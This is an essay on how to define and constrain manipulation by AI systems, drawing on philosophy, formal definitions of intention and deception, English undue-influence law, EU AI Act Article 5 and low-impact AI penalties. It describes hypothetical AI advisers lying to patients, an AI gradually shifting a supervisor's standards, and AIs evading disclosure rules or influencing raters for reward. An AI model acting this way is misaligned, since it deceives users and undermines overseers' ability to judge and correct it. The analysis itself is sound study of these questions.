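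Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, thinks that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many features they share with clear examples, and he gave up the search for conditions that every case meets. The features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and being intended to operate the person like a mechanism. He also argues that manipulation is not typically bad, since it includes soothing someone's insecurities to make a social occasion go better. If Cohen is right, a rule against manipulation would forbid much ordinary tact, and designers would still need to say which manipulation is undue.

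### Indifference to reasons

Unlike all these accounts, which focus on what the manipulator does to the other person, Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) focuses on what the manipulator leaves out. Klenk defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the manipulator does not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the target. In an example he takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she expects this to win her the election. Neither the arguments nor their effects need be bad, but Klenk thinks she is still manipulating the voters because she would have used anything that worked.

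The account suits machines particularly well. An algorithm that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells the most may settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it, even though nobody intended it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system manipulates in the full sense. Klenk thinks it does if its function is to influence people and revealing reasons plays no part in how it does so. His example is YouTube's video recommendation system, which may suggest an extremist video regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch it.

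But a great deal of harmless influence also fits this account. Klenk uses a shout of "Hold the door!" to illustrate influence with a purpose. The person shouting wants the door held and did not choose the words in order to show anyone why they should hold it, so on a strict reading the shout is manipulation. Klenk himself says the account must avoid classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

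He also leaves open what it takes to reveal a reason. One test he suggests compares the method the influencer used with the method they would have chosen to reveal reasons. A teacher could roughly describe the second method for an arithmetic lesson, but describing it for a conversation about whether to have children would require knowing what reasons the person has, and Byrnes doubts that there is always a definite answer.

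Klenk gives a separate account of what it is to be manipulated. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If a bad dream, rather than Iago, had led Othello to believe that Desdemona was unfaithful, the killing would still have been tragic, but Othello would not have been manipulated. If Iago had been a machine, Othello would still have been manipulated. This account depends openly on values, because using it requires a view of what people are entitled to from one another.

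### Four axes for an AI system

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four things that definitions of manipulation tend to include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They ask how researchers might measure each in a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone, but they do not defend a single definition.

An AI has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the AI's decisions, the features of its environment and its reward. If a path from a decision to the reward passes through the user's preferences, the AI has an incentive to change those preferences. For example, a recommender system rewarded for engagement over many weeks gets more reward by making its users easier to engage.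 Researchers can find such a path without judging whether the change is good. But they need to know what to put in the diagram, and Carroll and colleagues note that it may be hard to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences, or to be sure that the AI divides up the world in the same way. Incentives are neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system may fail to act on one, and an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

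Intent is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner give a more exact definition, in which an agent intends an action if it performs it, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to serve its goals better. Researchers can rarely read a language model's goals and expectations directly, but they could change how its actions affect people and check whether it adapts to keep its influence. There is no consensus on how to measure intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include a harmful act that a system tried once at random while exploring.

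Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Researchers could ask people whether the system influenced them, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. A rough substitute is to measure how well people understand the way the system works. Even with a perfect measure, researchers would still have to decide how unaware a person must be for the influence to count as covert. A user may not know how the system reaches its decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it exists, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer could hold in every context.

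Carroll and colleagues consider harm the axis of manipulation that most clearly depends on values. One proposal, from Jonathan Richens and co-authors, is that an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. For a recommender system, the alternative could be posts in random order, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. People would also have to agree on whether someone whose politics had moved to the left was now better or worse off. Some researchers avoid having to judge harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a tutoring system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more from them. They suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, for example how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. Users would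 then set the standard, though someone would still have to decide which of their wishes a system should respect.

### Stating intention and deception formally

Intention and deception have more exact definitions than the other elements. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a definition of intention in 2023, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains as follows. Suppose an outcome were guaranteed whatever the agent did. If some other policy would then suit the agent just as well, the agent chose its actual policy to bring about the outcome, and so intended it. The definition relies on the agent's behaviour and preferences, not on whether it has a mind.

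Suppose the patient deciding about surgery has an AI adviser that is rewarded only if she chooses surgery, and it gives her a false success rate. If she were certain to choose surgery anyway, the adviser would get the same reward by saying nothing, so it lied to get her to choose it. An adviser rewarded for accurate answers would prefer to tell her the true rate even if her choice were already certain. She may choose surgery because of what it tells her, but it did not intend her to.

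The same approach yields a definition of deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) takes it over from earlier work and states it for structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance, the players' decisions and their payoffs affect one another. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
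2. T has a false belief about the proposition.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

This definition separates the true success rate from the false one, which a limit on the size of the effect could not do. An adviser that wants the patient to have surgery intends the same result whichever rate it gives, but only the false rate gives her a false belief. The definition can also cover true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. If the listener comes to believe that this flight is unusually dangerous, and the speaker does not believe it, the speaker has deceived them without saying anything false. However, the conditions as worded require only that T has a false belief, not that S caused it.

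This definition does not cover framing. Suppose an insurer's AI wants the patient to refuse surgery and puts her off by giving her the correct death rate. The information is true, and she may have no false beliefs as a result. The AI researcher Tom Everitt has proposed a broader definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. It would include this case if the patient does not notice how the phrasing affects her.

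The objection is that whether influence is covert depends on the person. A statistician would convert the death rate into a survival rate at once and see why the insurer chose to quote the death rate. The same sentence, chosen for the same reason, would therefore manipulate one patient but not another. An AI could meet the definition only by modelling what each listener is likely to notice. Designers could instead base the rule on a typical listener, but they would have to accept that it won't protect people who notice less. Even then, the definition would not cover nagging or open emotional blackmail.

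### Definitions from 2026

Researchers who need to test current systems have combined these elements in different ways. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) puts covertness first, describing manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. It also lists features such as exploiting weaknesses and tailoring messages to the individual, but an act can count as manipulation without having all of them. This resembles Cohen's approach and has the same drawback when used as a rule, because somebody must decide how many features are enough.

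*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which deals with robots that adapt to their users, defines manipulation as exploiting people's thoughts or feelings to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system's or designer's objectives instead of the user's "reflective interests". Researchers can measure whether a robot steers its users towards more engagement, but the definition also depends on what users would want on reflection, which is much harder to establish.

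*CogManip* (2026), a test of how language models behave over long conversations, lists fifteen tactics and gives a rule for spotting each. Some rules compare the model's private reasoning with its reply. A model commits "fabrication", for instance, if its reasoning contains no solid evidence but its reply offers specific false data or references. A grader can check for that mismatch without deciding what is good for the user. Other rules need more judgement. "False urgency" covers telling people they must act immediately, which deprives them of time to think, but a chatbot should say that to someone having a heart attack. "Doubling down" covers a planned refusal to concede when the user challenges the model's view, which is the right response if the user is wrong.

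### Armstrong's two attempts

Despite his doubts, Armstrong has twice tried to characterise manipulation by its means. The first attempt was in the discussion below his short post *Hacking humans* (Armstrong, 2017). He observed that people often judge methods of persuasion by how powerful they are. They consider a quiet twenty-minute chat fine, a speech to a large crowd dubious, and keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message brainwashing. He worried that an AI might achieve with a quiet chat what humans can achieve only with the harsher methods.

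He then gave a test. If, under some set of conditions, an AI can convince any human of any belief, those conditions do not constrain its power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. The reasoning follows from how evidence works:

odds that the belief is true after persuasion = odds before × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false)

If the AI would convince the person equally often whether the belief was true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the belief is true don't change. The person's new conviction is then no evidence for the belief.

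Experiments suggest that ordinary conversation can come some way towards this. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three studies in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief in the theories as effectively as it lowered it. This falls well short of convincing anyone of anything, since the participants started out uncertain. But an observer who knew only that such a conversation had changed someone's mind could tell little about whether the change was for the better.

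The test needs a standard of truth but no standard of what is good. However, Armstrong called it a sufficient condition for distrusting a method, not a necessary one, so passing it does not show that a method is safe. The test judges the whole setting, so a teacher who used an all-powerful method to teach a true theorem would fail along with the fraud. It also applies only to beliefs that can be true or false, so it does not cover changes in what people want.

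*Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, Armstrong's second attempt, starts from the Petrov example. He separates manipulation from coercion, which he thinks is easier to define because people usually notice when their options narrow. He also argues that knowledge alone cannot turn an act into manipulation. A butler who serves porridge does not start manipulating Petrov just by learning what the porridge will do. Armstrong therefore proposes a no-aim condition, under which the AI gives no weight to its influence on the decision. He calls this a form of indifference, though he says its exact meaning still has to be worked out. It is almost the reverse of the indifference Klenk criticises, in which an influencer does not care whether the means reveal reasons.

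A reader objected that ignoring a known effect can be as bad as aiming for it. Someone who hands a child a deadly weapon that looks like a water pistol is responsible for what follows, whether or not they wanted it. The objection is sound, but it shows that an indifferent AI could do harm, not that it would be manipulating anyone. Another reader suggested that the butler could tell Petrov how breakfast will affect him, so that he could resist the effect if he wanted to. That would make the influence less covert, though the reader accepted that there is a limit to how much a far more intelligent AI could explain.

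A third reader proposed a version of the pink-pony test in which an AI has probably manipulated a shopper if the shopper would have ended up with blue shoes whatever they liked at the start. The reply was that a shop assistant who truthfully says only blue shoes are in stock would produce the same result. Telling the two cases apart still requires looking at how the influence worked.

### What facts can settle

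Some elements of these definitions are easier to apply without value judgements than others. The table uses the patient and her adviser as an example.

| Element | What facts can settle | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser changed her decision | Whether she would have chosen differently under the baseline | Which baseline to use |
| It intended the change | Whether another policy would have suited it as well if her choice had been certain | Nothing about what is good for her |
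| She has a false belief | Whether the belief is true | Nothing, if it concerns a matter of fact |
| She did not notice the influence | What she noticed and understood | How much she ought to have been able to notice |
| It left out something relevant | Whether she would have thought it important | Whether that is the right test of relevance |
| It made her too afraid | What she felt, and why | How much fear the operation deserves |
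| It harmed her | How her life differs from what it would have been | Which of the two lives is better |

Intention and false belief are enough to define deception, so a designer wouldn't need a theory of what is good for people to forbid an AI from deceiving them. The rule would still be hard to enforce, because enforcing it requires knowing what the AI believes and prefers. It would also permit the insurer's choice of phrasing and every kind of pressure. A definition that covers these has to draw on the lower rows of the table.

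Several accounts fill those rows with the standards of the person being influenced. Breakey uses what the listener would find important, and Noggle's treatment of pressure uses the person's own better judgement. An observer can learn these standards by asking, without sharing them. Designers then have fewer values to settle in advance, but an AI that is still learning what people value would not yet know their standards, and it might change them during the conversation.

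## The view that people should judge case by case, as courts do

English judges have dealt with undue influence for more than two centuries without defining it. They decide whether one person improperly influenced another in a particular transaction, so they do not need a formula that sorts every influence in advance. Designers of AI systems could likewise let people judge in each case whether an AI's influence is undue.

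The leading modern statement of the doctrine is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) lists among the most prominent cases on the subject. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, heard eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had improperly pressed her to sign. In seven, the bank was trying to enforce its claim on the home, and in the eighth the wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

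Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, observed that people constantly try to influence one another's decisions. The law limits the means they may use. Influence is undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise, because people gain and use influence in too many ways. Lord Clyde added that undue influence is easier to recognise than to analyse in the abstract.

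The word "fairly" requires a value judgement, and Byrnes considers the idea of "free will" confused. Judges can still use this wording because they only have to decide whether the evidence shows that this husband abused his influence over this wife.

### Who has to explain

Normally, whoever alleges undue influence must prove it. That is hard when the pressure took place in private, so courts allow an indirect route. The person complaining must establish two facts:

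1. She trusted the other person to look after her affairs, or he had some other ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

The court may then infer that he abused his influence unless he produces evidence to the contrary. Lawyers call this shifting the burden of proof to him, although they mean only that he now needs to rebut the inference.

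In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father had persuaded his children to pledge property due to them under their parents' marriage settlement as security for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children were still under their father's control and knew little about business, and the father did not appear in court to explain himself. The children won, and the judge never had to establish what the father had said to them or at what point persuasion turns into pressure.

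The law presumes influence, but not abuse of it, in some relationships, including doctor and patient, solicitor and client, and parent and child. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent, or every patient who agrees to pay a doctor's fee. The second fact excludes such cases. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

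Values matter here because a judge needs some view of what people ordinarily do out of friendship, affection or charity. Judges had struggled with this in the case of wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts. Such a wife takes on a serious liability and, on a narrow view, gets nothing for it, but her family may live off the business she is helping to rescue. Lord Nicholls concluded that these guarantees do not ordinarily call for an explanation, although a particular one might. He was applying the rule called J in the comparison with the no-effect condition, but only to one kind of transaction, and he did not write out the rest of the rule.

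The doctrine departs from two of the criteria that Armstrong and others considered. A court can find undue influence even if the transaction did the person no harm. According to the House of Lords, a person may also fully understand what a large gift will mean for them and still be acting under someone else's undue influence.

An AI adviser would often meet the first condition, because people trust it. The second is harder to apply. If an insurer's AI talked many patients out of expensive operations, the insurer's savings would call for an explanation. But if a chatbot leaves someone with a different opinion about feminism, no property changes hands and nobody obviously gains. People often change their opinions after talking to someone, so a judge would have little reason to find the change suspicious.

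### Precautions instead of a verdict

The banks in *Etridge* faced a problem more like an AI designer's. They had to decide whether to lend before anyone had complained, and they could not know what a husband had said to his wife at home. Lord Nicholls thought it neither desirable nor practical for them to investigate, since many wives would resent the questions and their answers would be largely inconclusive.

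He acknowledged that the only way to protect every wife would be to prohibit guarantees of this kind altogether, which would be the counterpart of a rule that an AI must not influence anyone. He rejected a ban because it would harm couples and small businesses. A home is the most valuable asset of most couples who own one, and they should be free to borrow against it. Businesses with fewer than ten employees made up about 95% of the country's businesses and provided nearly a third of its jobs, and loans secured on the owner's home were an important source of their funding.

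The House of Lords instead gave banks a procedure to follow whenever someone guarantees another person's debts for non-commercial reasons, however much or little the two trust each other. When a wife guarantees her husband's debts, for example, the bank writes to her directly and asks her to name a solicitor. It sends the solicitor the relevant financial information and lends only after he confirms in writing that he has advised her. The solicitor must meet her without her husband, explain that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, tell her how much she would owe, make clear that the choice is hers, and ask whether she wants to go ahead. He may advise against it, but he may stop her only in glaring cases.

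A bank can follow these steps without any theory of undue influence. They do not eliminate the risk, and the judges did not claim they would. Lawyers for the wives argued that the advice solicitors gave in practice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade. The judges also allowed the husband's solicitor to advise the wife, mainly to save money, provided the solicitor saw no conflict of interest.

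A designer could copy the procedure by requiring a second opinion before a user acts on an AI's advice about surgery or a mortgage. The second adviser would have to be independent of the first, which may be hard to arrange if people come to rely on the same few AI systems for most of their advice.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European legislators have tried to write a general rule. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. That month, the European Commission published guidelines on all the practices that Article 5 prohibits. The guidelines run to well over 100 pages, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. They give the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts.

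Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the wording of the ban, which has five main parts.

| Wording | What somebody has to decide | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | How the system influences people, and whether that method is manipulative | Fact and judgement |
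| "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" | What the system was meant to do or did, and what undistorted behaviour would be | Fact and judgement |
| "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | How much a person needs to know, and how much impairment is too much | Judgement |
| "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" | What the person would have done | Counterfactual |
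| "significant harm" | Whether the result, or the likely result, is bad enough | Judgement |

The first part uses the word "manipulative" without defining it. Subliminal techniques are easier to identify. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers them covert by nature because they work below conscious awareness. For other techniques, the guidelines contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. Transparency is partly a matter of fact, but somebody has to judge what respecting autonomy requires.

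The second part covers both aims and effects, so a company cannot escape the ban just by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. However, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu (one of the explanatory statements that precede the articles), it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the AI system. The same recital allows for harms that build up over time, which matters for a chatbot that people use every day.

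The fourth part is a counterfactual condition, but it doesn't specify the baseline. This matters in the invented example of the patient and her adviser. If the adviser stays silent, 40 of every 100 patients choose surgery, and if it gives a false success rate, 70 do. Suppose the lie dissuades nobody from surgery. Then 40 of those 70 would have chosen it anyway, and the lie changed the decisions of the other 30. For a patient picked at random from the 70, the chance that the lie changed her decision is 30/70, or about 43%. On these figures alone, she could not show that it probably did.

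If the baseline is an honest adviser, even the difference between the groups disappears, because 70 patients in 100 also choose surgery when told the true success rate. The lie would then appear to have changed nothing, although most people would still think the adviser had wronged its patients.

English law is more lenient on this point. *Undue Influence* (2002), a note in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, reports a Court of Appeal decision after *Etridge* that the person complaining need not prove she would have refused the transaction but for the influence. Article 5 mentions groups as well as individuals, so a regulator might rely on the 30 extra operations per 100 patients without identifying the 30 patients. The regulator would still have to defend choosing silence as the baseline.

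Requiring significant harm also makes the ban narrower than the English doctrine. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a system is prohibited only if it meets every condition. Its examples include chatbots that encourage users to harm themselves, which few people would dispute, whatever their theory of manipulation. An AI that used guilt to make someone visit their parents more often would probably fall outside the ban, however manipulative it was.

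The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of July 2026, has since amended Article 5 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law also gives new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI.

The legislators could be much more specific about intimate images than about manipulation. They list the body parts that count and require a credible depiction of a person's face, voice or body. They also make a company liable for images it did not intend its system to produce if those images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. An official can check most of this by looking at an image. To apply the ban on manipulation, the official would have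 to know what someone would otherwise have decided and how well they were able to decide it.

### Rules that a model applies to itself

In the constitution it published for its Claude AI models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their capacity to reason. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also gives Claude a test: if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

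The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, instead forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. They count hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively as steering. This rule is mainly about the assistant's aim. It would cover the adviser in the two-option example who shows a person evidence about only one option, if the adviser does so for a purpose of its own.

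In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm on a large scale. The company uses the threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, but the threshold is not a test that a model can apply during a conversation.

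Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are closer to a judge's standards than to a formula. A model has to decide how much fear an operation warrants, or which facts are relevant, much as a judge decides what calls for an explanation. But during the conversation, the model is judging its own conduct. This is like asking the husband in *Etridge* whether he had pressed his wife too hard. A conscientious husband might answer honestly, and the disclosure test would help him notice what he was doing, but the test would do less to restrain a husband who sincerely believed he was only giving good advice.

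### When the influencer can change the standard

A designer could train an AI to predict which interactions people would consider good or bad, instead of giving it written rules. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes expects this to seem like the obvious solution to people who work on language models. He regards it as giving up on a precise definition and relying on human judgement instead. His fear that an AI with a strong goal would gradually shift social norms applies here too, because the AI would be shifting the judgement that sets its standard.

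An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a supervisor rates an AI's proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, and her own view starts at 0. She rejects any proposal more than 1 point from her current view. If each proposal she accepts moves her view up 1 point, she will be at 50 after accepting fifty proposals. She will have approved every step, even though she would have rejected a proposal at 50 when she started.

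The designer could prevent this by always using her original view as the standard, but that would also stop her from learning anything that changed her mind for good reasons. To allow some changes and not others, she would need a way to separate good influence from bad, which is what her judgement was supposed to provide.

One reader of Byrnes's essay accepted that telling help from manipulation requires judgement but thought that people could judge well enough. The reader proposed that a user tell an obedient AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulation, and to report any borderline cases. The AI might then disclose that it likes pink ponies and plans to keep presenting futures that show ponies in a good light. The user could allow or forbid this. The reader thought that if an honest AI still persuaded the user to want a world full of ponies, the user must really like that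 world.

Another reader replied that the AI would search for methods that the user would no longer consider manipulative by that stage of the conversation, though the same user might have been horrified to hear about them beforehand. The AI could also steer the user away from asking the awkward question, arrange for someone else to ask it, or settle its plans in advance so that the honest answer sounded harmless.

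The first reader answered that this assumes an AI that is looking for a way around the rule. One that sincerely wanted to follow the user's instructions would use all its intelligence to detect manipulation, including its own. That is a fair answer, but it makes training the hard part, since the designer must first produce an AI that wants this more than anything else. The second reader doubted that current methods would produce such an AI, because they may leave it with some desire for positive feedback, which it could satisfy by influencing the people who give the feedback.

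Byrnes also considered making an AI bad at manipulation, as a brilliant engineer can be socially clueless. He doubts this would last, because a sufficiently capable system would eventually work out how people respond. His objection applies most strongly to such systems. A weaker AI that talks to people for a few minutes at a time has less opportunity to change a whole society's standards, though many copies with the same leaning might have more.

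### Agreeing beforehand

If an AI might change people's standards, people could state those standards before the AI starts. The reader who gave therapy and coaching as examples of influence by consent thought the essay made the problem sound more hopeless than it is. People can sometimes work out which kinds of influence they would be glad of afterwards, and agree to those in advance. The reader warned against going much further, because predicting what someone would want after many changes requires strong assumptions about how minds work.

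Letting people choose how an AI may influence them works best when they already have a goal. A smoker who wants to quit might ask an AI to use guilt, fear and nagging every time they mention cigarettes. Some philosophers would still call these methods manipulative, but the smoker chose both the methods and the purpose. Someone who asks an AI to help them decide whether they want children cannot set a purpose in the same way, because they are still working out what they want. They could still rule out some methods, such as lying or late-night conversations when they are tired.

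Consent also has to cover what actually happens. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people cannot consent to covert influence, because they do not know it is happening. And people who agree to see a therapist have not agreed to regard anything the therapist does as help.

*Etridge* also shows that the consent may itself result from undue influence. Every wife in the case had signed something, so the judges looked at how she came to sign. For future cases, they required someone to explain the risks to the wife without her husband present. By analogy, an AI should not be the one to persuade a user to accept its methods. The user would set the terms before the first conversation, preferably with advice from someone else, and could withdraw them later.

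That arrangement protects a choice made at one moment, but people may interact with an AI for years. If a user later asks the AI to drop a restriction, the designer has to decide whether to follow the new wish or the old one. The new wish may reflect experience or the AI's influence. Refusing all changes would hold people to their earlier opinions, so somebody would have to judge the request, ideally without relying on the AI's account of it.

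### What a court has that a designer lacks

Courts judge events that are over, whereas a designer has to set an AI's rules before the conversations take place. In most of the *Etridge* cases, the bank was already claiming the house, so the judges could see what the guarantee had led to. Hindsight is also less reliable when the influence has changed what a person wants, as in brainwashing. Even courts miss such cases, because a person who remains persuaded is unlikely to complain.

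A court also hears from two sides, each with a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's account. In several of the appeals, nobody had yet cross-examined the wives about their allegations, and the House of Lords sent Mrs Wallace's and Mrs Harris's cases to trial instead of deciding them on written statements. A user who wonders whether an AI has manipulated her may have little to go on beyond her own memory and what the AI tells her. Unless somebody investigates for her, she has to assess that evidence herself.

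The people before a court are also roughly as capable as the judge. A judge knows from ordinary life that a husband will exaggerate the prospects of his business, and Lord Nicholls warned courts not to treat every exaggeration of this kind as a misstatement. Judges can recognise an unusual transaction because they know what usual ones look like. An AI that understood persuasion far better than any judge might get its way through a conversation that seemed ordinary, as Armstrong feared when he compared a quiet chat with brainwashing.

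Designers have one advantage over the judges in *Etridge*, who could not listen to what the husbands had said at home. A company can record every word its AI says, subject to its users' privacy. It can also try different wordings on different groups and measure how many people change their decisions. This would provide much better evidence about the counterfactual part of Article 5 than a court usually has about a marriage, although people would still have to judge the other parts.

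A court that finds undue influence can also undo the transaction by setting the guarantee aside, so the wife keeps her home. If a company discovers that its AI has improperly changed what many users want, it can correct the AI, but cancelling a document won't restore what those users wanted before.

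## Requiring no important effect on the world

Since nobody can reliably undo a change in what people want, designers have looked for conditions that an AI could satisfy without anyone judging its conduct afterward. In 2015, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed that an AI do its task but otherwise leave the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on.

They worried less about persuasion than about a powerful AI turning a harmless goal into a disaster. An AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a patient's cancer could succeed by killing every cell in her body. Designers could add exceptions to the goal, but a more powerful AI would need a longer list of them. Limiting the AI's total impact would make the list unnecessary.

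*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to distrust incomplete goals. It models a person who cares about several features of the world that compete for limited resources, and an AI whose goal includes only some of them. The AI can do better on its goal by taking resources away from the features left out. In the paper's example, a content recommender affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but its goal covers only the first two. Total value rises for a while and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, any such omission eventually leaves the person worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, and they see this as theoretical support for limiting an AI's impact.

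### A goal minus a penalty

The AI's objective has two parts:

U = u − μR

Here u is the AI's score on its task, R is an impact penalty, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u and choose a task where the AI can easily get close to that limit, so that it gains little from extreme measures.

They suggest sending the AI's "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. This gives a real probability to the baseline world, in which nobody switched the AI on. They call the signal's arrival X and its failure to arrive not-X. The AI will almost certainly run, but it can still estimate what would have happened otherwise. They would also seal the AI in a box so that people outside cannot tell whether it is running. The box is meant to stop people from reacting to the AI's mere existence, while the penalty restrains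 what it does.

To compare the two worlds, they describe each by a list of millions or billions of varied facts, the list that includes the air pressure in Dhaka. If V_w is the set of values that these facts take in world w, one possible penalty is:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|

The AI estimates how likely each possible set of values is if the AI is on and if it is off, and R is the largest gap between the two estimates for any set.

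The list must leave out most facts about the world. If it recorded the position of every atom, no complete description could be true both with the AI on and with it off. An AI that could predict every atom would be certain of one description given X and of a different one given not-X. R would then equal 1, its maximum, for every action, whether the AI filtered one email or conquered the planet. Designers must also exclude facts that depend directly on X, such as the AI's own electricity use, though they could include the whole county's.

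Even with a well-chosen list, a penalty based only on the largest gap can miss large changes. Suppose the list has 100 yes-or-no facts that would be like independent fair coin tosses without the AI, and the AI fixes the first at "yes". Half of the 2^100 possible sets of values become impossible and the other half become twice as likely. No probability has changed by more than 1/2^100, so R is almost zero, although the AI completely controls the first fact. Adding up all the gaps would reveal the change, because the total is 1 out of a possible 2. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the largest gap only as one option and say that softer versions might work too.

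The list describes the world at large, which is its main limitation for anyone worried about undue influence. An AI could manipulate one patient through guilt into refusing an operation and still meet the condition, because this would barely affect the air pressure in Dhaka or share prices in Shanghai. An AI that changed millions of votes would probably be penalized, but as with any limit on the size of an effect, the penalty would be just as heavy if it had used honest arguments.

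### Information and traces

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how much one learns from knowing X. If an AI has taken over the world, knowing that somebody switched it on reveals more about the future than almost any other fact, whereas it reveals little if the AI has had little impact. To make this precise, they take a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible futures differently. R is the largest difference that knowing X, rather than not-X, makes to any expected score, whatever other facts one already knows.

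Another variant treats impact as detectability. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little effect on the present. Similarly, one could ask whether an ideal observer examining the world fifty years from now could tell if the AI had ever run. An observer with all the data might always be able to tell, so Armstrong and Levinstein measure how much randomly chosen data the observer needs before the expected evidence favours one answer by more than ten to one. This amount, R, rises as impact falls, so a designer would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty.

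Because this penalty depends on how detectable an effect is, it favours influence that leaves no trace. It therefore fits awkwardly with a rule against manipulation, since several definitions treat covertness as a sign of manipulation.

### Important and negative effects

Since everything an AI does has some effect, Armstrong and Levinstein are really interested in "no important impact". They add that designers want low negative impact but cannot define in advance which impacts are negative, which is the same difficulty that made undue influence hard to define. The penalty avoids this difficulty by counting good and bad changes alike. An AI could therefore receive a large penalty for curing a common disease, because the cure would change hospital admissions, share prices and the size of the population.

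Judging which effects are important also requires a standard. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an example of Armstrong's in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If importance were measured by the mass displaced, this would count as far more important than killing every human being. A measure that ranks the killings higher has to reflect what people care about.

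### Turning down the penalty

An AI that avoids all impact is useless, so the designer has to choose a μ that allows some. The obvious method is to start with a μ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer could lower μ a million times without any result, and that the next reduction could lead straight to dangerous behaviour.

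An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an AI has three options:

- Doing nothing has u = 0 and R = 0.
- A modest plan has u = 0.5 and R = 0.10.
- A sweeping plan has u = 1 and R = 0.15.

| μ | Nothing | Modest plan | Sweeping plan | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.80 | Nothing |
| 8 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.20 | Nothing |
| 6 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Sweeping plan |
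| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Sweeping plan |

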